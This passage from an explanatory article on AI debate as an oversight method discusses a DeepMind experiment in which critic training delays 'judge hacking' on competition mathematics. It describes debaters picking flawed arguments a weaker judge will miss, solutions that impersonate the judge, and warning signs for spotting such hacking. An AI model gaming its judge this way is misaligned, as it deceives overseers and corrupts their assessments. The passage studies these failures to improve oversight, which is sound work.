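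The advocates were also about as able as the people they addressed. An MBA student who made a bad argument risked having a classmate notice the flaw. A debater that is far more capable than its judge can choose among many bad arguments and use only those whose flaws the judge will miss. An equally capable critic is supposed to point out these flaws, but the same judge must still recognise that the critic is right. The management experiments had no comparable gap in ability, so they cannot show whether a critic helps more or less as the gap widens.

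### From mathematics to open questions

All the accuracy results come from questions with known answers. The DeepMind experiment shows that training with a critic can delay judge hacking on competition mathematics, with a judge somewhat weaker than the generator and from the same model family. The team hopes to extend the method to "fuzzy" tasks, such as open-ended research or trade-offs between values, where nobody has an answer key.

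Mathematics may be easier to judge in one respect, because a judge can often check a doubtful step, whereas a plausible but empty argument about values or strategy is harder to expose. But the experiment's scoring made the judge's task harder than necessary. The verdict depended only on the final answer, so exposing a false step did not settle it. The generator might have made a second mistake that cancelled the first, and the judge would have to solve the problem to find out. On an open question, developers could ask the judge to assess the reasoning itself, which is closer to what debate was designed for.

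The main practical difficulty is that judge hacking looks like success to someone without an answer key, because the reward goes up and the judge grows more convinced. Some warning signs in these experiments were visible even without the key. A critic won almost every debate, solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge, and the judge's assessments became much shorter. Developers can watch for the same signs on open questions, but a debater that exploits a subtler weakness may show none of them.
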